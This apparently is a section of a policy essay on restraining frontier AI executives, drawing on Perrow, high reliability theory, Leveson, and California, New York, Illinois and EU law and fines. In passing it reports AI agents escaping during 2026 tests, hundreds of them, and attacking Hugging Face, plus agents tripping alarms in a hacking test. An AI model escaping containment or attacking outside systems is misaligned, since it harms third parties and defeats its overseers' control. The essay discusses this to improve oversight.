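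Developers already have safety frameworks, but these have important gaps. OpenAI had said it would update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, because it had not yet specified safeguards for that level. According to Not For Private Gain, it then rated Astra Critical for hacking ability without making the update. Its staff did put safeguards in place, including isolated testing and extra monitoring, but had to devise them when the model already existed. Executives aren't bound by safeguards the company has yet to specify, and strict ones are hardest to write when a valuable product is nearly ready.

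Exceptions can also become routine, as NASA's waivers for the shuttle's boosters did. A board that has ten minutes to consider a request will probably grant it. It would help if the directors had to hear from the person who objects to the release as well as the one who wants it, and if the company later had to publish how many waivers the board granted.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would put outsiders inside the companies permanently. Apollo had only three days with Astra. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months, see which tests the staff dropped, and hear about an escaped agent while engineers were still debating what it meant. Executives would also find it harder to keep a warning to themselves if someone who didn't depend on them for promotion had already heard it.

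Anthropic and OpenAI have made little visible progress since they promised to do this. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company still intends to accept the evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in their pilot review at OpenAI, which is an encouraging sign of what outsiders can discover when a company gives them access.

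But a company can limit what outsiders examine and publish, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and with the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. It can also ask evaluators to leave, and those who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. Neither company is publicly known to have given evaluators the power to stop a release.

Embedded evaluators may not need the power to halt a launch if they can talk to somebody who has it. OpenAI's safety committee has that power but depends on the company for its information, while an embedded evaluator would have the information but no authority. If evaluators had the right to go directly to Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, or to the directors appointed by Anthropic's Trust, a safety lead with two days left before a launch would no longer have to decide by herself. The companies would have to write that right into the evaluators'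 contracts and publish the terms, so that outsiders could see if anyone removed it.

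## Safety culture, company structure and outside law

An evaluator who has the right to call a director must still decide to call, and the director must take the call seriously. Many people who study accidents therefore care most about an organization's safety culture, the habits and beliefs about safety that its members share. Perrow thought this was the wrong priority, and complained that consultants and academics had made a "mantra" of changing the culture while neglecting structure and power.

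### Perrow's case against cultural remedies

NASA was Perrow's main example. He wrote that the independent investigators of both shuttle disasters blamed a failed safety culture, and that their finding after *Challenger* led to no change that could have prevented the loss of *Columbia*. Investigators also blamed the culture at Millstone and Davis-Besse. He thought such findings change little because an effective safety culture would threaten top executives' other interests. If engineers at Northeast Utilities had felt free to refuse unsafe work, the company could hardly have cut maintenance so far.

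Perrow simplifies the NASA story. The *Challenger* commission wrote about schedule pressure and a "silent" safety program, and the term "safety culture" became common only after Chernobyl, three months after the *Challenger* accident. NASA also tried a structural fix, a new safety office at headquarters. But *Columbia*'s investigators found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle program's safety work and that safety staff still depended on the programs for money. NASA's history is therefore evidence against weak reforms of any kind. But this one was weak because the people under scrutiny controlled the budget, which is the kind of reason Perrow had in mind.

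### Organizations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues were more hopeful. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where accidents are rare although the work is dangerous, and developed high reliability theory, which holds that a well-run organization can make up for the weaknesses of the people in it. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* lists the features they found in common. Leaders put safety first and say so consistently, training is continuous, important tasks have backups, people near a danger can act on it themselves, and everybody learns from near misses. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later added advice for managers, such as watching for weak signals of trouble and deferring to whoever knows most about the problem.

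Understanding Society points out that Weick and Sutcliffe say little about cost and profit pressures, or about giving safety executives authority independent of the people who run the business. Perrow would have said that Weick and Sutcliffe left out the main problem.

Leveson and colleagues raise a different objection, that the researchers chose organizations with good safety records and looked for what these had in common. This can't establish that the common features kept them safe, because organizations with bad records might have the same features. The organizations studied also had unusual advantages. Their staff understood the technology almost completely, the technology changed slowly, and safety seldom conflicted with the job. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, but it may not be able to in a war. A frontier AI developer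 has none of these advantages, because its staff don't fully understand their models and replace them every few months, and the company needs to sell them.

They also think accident records contradict Perrow's ratings of whole industries. He put nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet none has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated much lower, has a long history of disasters. They prefer to treat safety as a matter of control, in which people at every level, from the legislature down to the operator, must set limits on the level below and get accurate reports back.

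### What each school would advise an AI company

When agents taking a hacking test set off an alarm at OpenAI in June 2026, the staff on call advised against stopping the test. A high reliability theorist would tell OpenAI to treat such an alarm as a weak signal of something worse, and to let the most junior responder stop a test without asking anyone. Similarly, the lowest-ranking sailor on a US Navy carrier can abort a landing.

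Leveson and colleagues think this rule works on aircraft carriers because the sky is nearly empty and a plane can safely go round again. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from another runway. Stopping an AI test is more like the carrier case because testing the model can wait, so the rule should transfer well. Leveson and colleagues would presumably also want a firm limit, such as no internet access for models under test, and a quick way for leaders to learn of any breach.

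Perrow would probably ask what happens to the junior responder the first time she delays an important launch.

Executives may also be wrong about what haste gains them. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's program to return people to the Moon and found that trying to speed it up made safety much worse and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because hurried work had to be redone. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results surprised the managers. If AI development works the same way, better information might change some executives' minds without the threat of punishment. But this was a simulation of a spacecraft program, and an AI company may gain more from haste because it can sell a flawed model and repair it later.

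### Regulation first, then lawsuits

Because workers and neighbours don't elect a company's executives, Perrow thought the main defence against executive failure would have to be regulation, followed by lawsuits when companies break the rules. He expected more from better regulation than from reforming organizations or their executives, but not much from any of them. So he also wanted smaller organizations, so that each failure would do less damage.

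Perrow wanted legislators to make lawsuits workable by defining specific violations that citizens could sue over. Companies would then buy insurance, and an insurer might charge a safer company less. But insurers have little reason to inspect companies if the public will pay for a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act, for example, limits how much American nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. Lawsuits can also open a company's files, as the one against Northeast Utilities did.

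Perrow also had serious doubts about regulators, and his favourite example was the Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. After a leak there in 1985, federal inspectors imposed what Perrow called a trivial fine. The company promised to store only as much of the toxic gas as it needed for production, but soon went back to storing huge amounts. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion there killed two workers and could have released 4,000 gallons of the chemical. The inspectors had apparently never noticed that the owners were ignoring the storage limit.

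Perrow called this incompetence, and thought the inspectors had seen what they were predisposed to see. Regulatory capture is worse, because the industry gains influence over the people meant to restrain it. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* says that public opinion can counter that influence, but people lose interest or care mainly about dangers close to home. Campaign groups last longer, and reporters can expose a failing agency.

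AI companies and their allies can also apply pressure before there is any agency to capture. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law in May after xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

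Voters may push the other way. The Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, went on to beat a sitting state senator in his party's primary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November elections. This attention may not last, and some of it surely concerned electricity bills.

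In Issues in Science and Technology, Lewis Branscomb made the more basic objection that Perrow's remedies depend on the same governments and companies he expects to fail. This is a good reason to prefer rules that need little from a regulator. An inspector can more easily check whether a company has published a document than whether its model is safe.

### Would smaller AI companies be safer?

Perrow's argument for small organizations works best when the damage depends on the size of the site. A tank with a quarter as much poison can harm fewer people. Suppose one large AI company has a 4 percent chance each year of a serious executive failure, and the government splits it into four companies that each have the same 4 percent chance. The chance that at least one fails rises to about 15 percent. If each failure does a quarter of the damage, the average damage per year is unchanged, and the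 worst single failure is much smaller.

The split looks worse if competition makes the new companies hurry. If each company's chance rises to 6 percent, the average damage goes up by half. If a small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's, the average damage is four times as high even if the new companies don't hurry.

The harm an AI model can do depends mainly on its capabilities, and a company with few employees can own a very capable model. Splitting a developer might leave each part without enough money to train such models, which would reduce the danger. But investors could then pay for new computers, and more companies would be competing. American Scientist made a similar objection to Perrow's plan for moving people and industry out of dangerous places, arguing that it would transfer risks without reducing them.

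Nobody appears to have tested the effect of splitting up AI developers. Weak evidence suggests that pressure from rivals would be the larger effect, since three developers have written in their safety policies that a competitor's conduct could change their safeguards. But a policy that allows a company to weaken its safeguards doesn't establish that more competitors would make it do so, and Hausman found that nuclear reactors became safer after they moved into a competitive market.

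Perrow accepted that nuclear plants and the chemical industry could not become networks of small firms. He suggested partial steps instead, such as moving a reactor's spent fuel to a separate site. An AI developer could similarly run fewer agents at a time and keep them on separate networks. If 20 agents had escaped in July rather than hundreds, they might still have attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had fewer to stop.

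One advantage of having several developers is that they are easier to regulate. A regulator can more easily shut down one company's model if customers can buy another, and a single dominant company would have more influence over Congress.

### What the laws do about an executive who overrides a warning

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an executive who ignores the company's own framework may be breaking the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines roughly as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Staff who assess such dangers have legal protection when they report one. Large developers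 must let them report anonymously inside the company and must pass the reports to directors every quarter.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The prohibition was the only provision in these state laws that would have directly stopped an executive from going ahead with a release.

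Illinois passed the third of these laws, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise concerns. Unlike the first two laws, SB 315 also requires an annual outside audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules start in January 2027 and the audits a year later. An auditor who comes once a year can't stop an imminent launch, but may find an objection that an executive dismissed months earlier, and executives who expect auditors to look may be more careful.

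Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier ai* (2026) notes. The same is true of California's law, so neither gives citizens the right to sue that Perrow wanted.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern who checks AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify AI models, and early versions would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This protection might encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also weaken the second of Perrow's defences. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules against conflicts of interest. Without a register, a company could hire whichever auditor is easiest to please.

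The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It is less clear when the Commission can use these powers. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*), and the 2026 incidents happened in tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the law applies once a model escapes and affects the European market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this.

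The Commission also depends on the companies for information. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

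The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. Donald Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are sensible promises, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

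Perrow wrote that companies that signed up to voluntary environmental standards cut their emissions less than companies that didn't, presumably because they expected to escape scrutiny. The companies that find it hardest to cut pollution may also be the keenest to sign up. Either way, signing up is poor evidence that a company will behave well.

| Rule | Status | What it does about an overriding executive |
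|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Makes the company follow its own policy, and sends staff reports to directors |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Would let approved private bodies certify models |
| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | Would register auditors and limit their conflicts of interest |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Requires published safety plans and incident reports |
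| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Adds a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act | Commission powers since August 2026 | Lets the Commission demand information, restrict a model and impose large fines |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Relies on voluntary controls, auditors and board committees |

Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Perrow had complained about such federal overrides in 2007, when Congress was turning federal safety standards from a minimum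 that states could exceed into a maximum.

The industry wants a single national rule, arguing that companies can't easily follow fifty different ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, repeated this argument on 1 December. The concern is reasonable in general, but it is weaker here because Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonized.

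Under these laws, none of the three states can order a company to hold back a model. Lau and colleagues report that the business group Leadership Now Project has asked Congress to give the federal government that power over models that pose catastrophic risks, and to write liability rules for AI.

### What a fine has to outweigh

In 1993 Northeast Utilities paid a fine equal to about 0.14 percent of what its cuts saved in a year. Fines for AI developers can be compared with the gain from releasing a model a month early. For OpenAI, that gain is at most about $600 million, based on the earlier estimate from its growth. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.17 percent of that amount, and $3 million for each later violation, or 0.5 percent.

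The EU's maximum is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. If OpenAI earned $40 billion in a year, four times its third-quarter revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, twice the gain. Whether this deters an executive depends on how likely he thinks the fine is:

expected fine = chance of a fine × size of the fine

If the chance of the maximum fine is 50 percent, the expected fine is $600 million and the company breaks even by releasing early. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected fine is $120 million and an early release leaves the company $480 million ahead on average. If the Commission usually imposed a third of the maximum, or $400 million, the company would gain from an early release even if it were certain to be fined.

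Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the maximum depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so the most the Commission could have fined it in 2026 was about $138 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue in about 18 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum will rise to at least $1 billion in 2027.

The power to restrict a model may therefore be a better deterrent than the fine. Suppose a fifth of OpenAI's revenue came from Europe. If the Commission blocked all of the company's models there, OpenAI would lose about $670 million a month until it complied. The Commission might hesitate to cut off European businesses that rely on those models, which is another reason to want several suppliers.

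The company also pays the fine, not the executive who made the decision. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports and sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. A similar law for AI could require chief executives to sign a list of unresolved safety objections before each major release, so that they could not later deny having heard them.

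### Which conditions each fix affects

A fix can prevent executive failure by making any of the four conditions less likely. It can also leave better evidence of a failure that happens anyway.

| Fix | Warning | Knowing choice | Competing interest | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety culture | Staff notice and report more | Little effect on a determined executive | Little effect | Staff correct some dangers early |
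| Protected reporting | Reaches directors or officials | Harder to deny later | No effect | Falls only if someone acts |
| Outside audits | Auditors may find a buried warning | Leaves a record | No effect | Falls only if someone acts |
| Power to restrict a model | No direct effect | Someone else can overrule it | Going ahead may lose sales | Stops or limits the danger |
| Fines and lawsuits | Suits can reveal it afterwards | Suits can reveal it afterwards | Reduce the gain from going ahead | Suits can compensate victims |
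| Smaller companies | No clear effect | No clear effect | May grow with more rivals | Smaller only if harm depends on size |

A better safety culture helps most with the first condition and very little with the second. It may make executive failure easier to prove, because executives whose staff speak freely will hear more warnings that they could ignore. Changes in structure and law do more to restrain executives, but most of them depend on somebody reporting a problem first. An anonymous reporting channel doesn't help if engineers have stopped seeing the problem as odd, as NASA's engineers did with falling foam.

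Culture and structure therefore depend on each other, and Millstone is an example. In 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to hire an outside team to check whether employees could raise safety concerns without fear, and the NRC kept the reactors shut until it was satisfied. The first one restarted in 1998. Managers there had to change how they treated their engineers to sell electricity again. None of the AI laws now in force makes a company's sales depend on whether its staff feel free to object.
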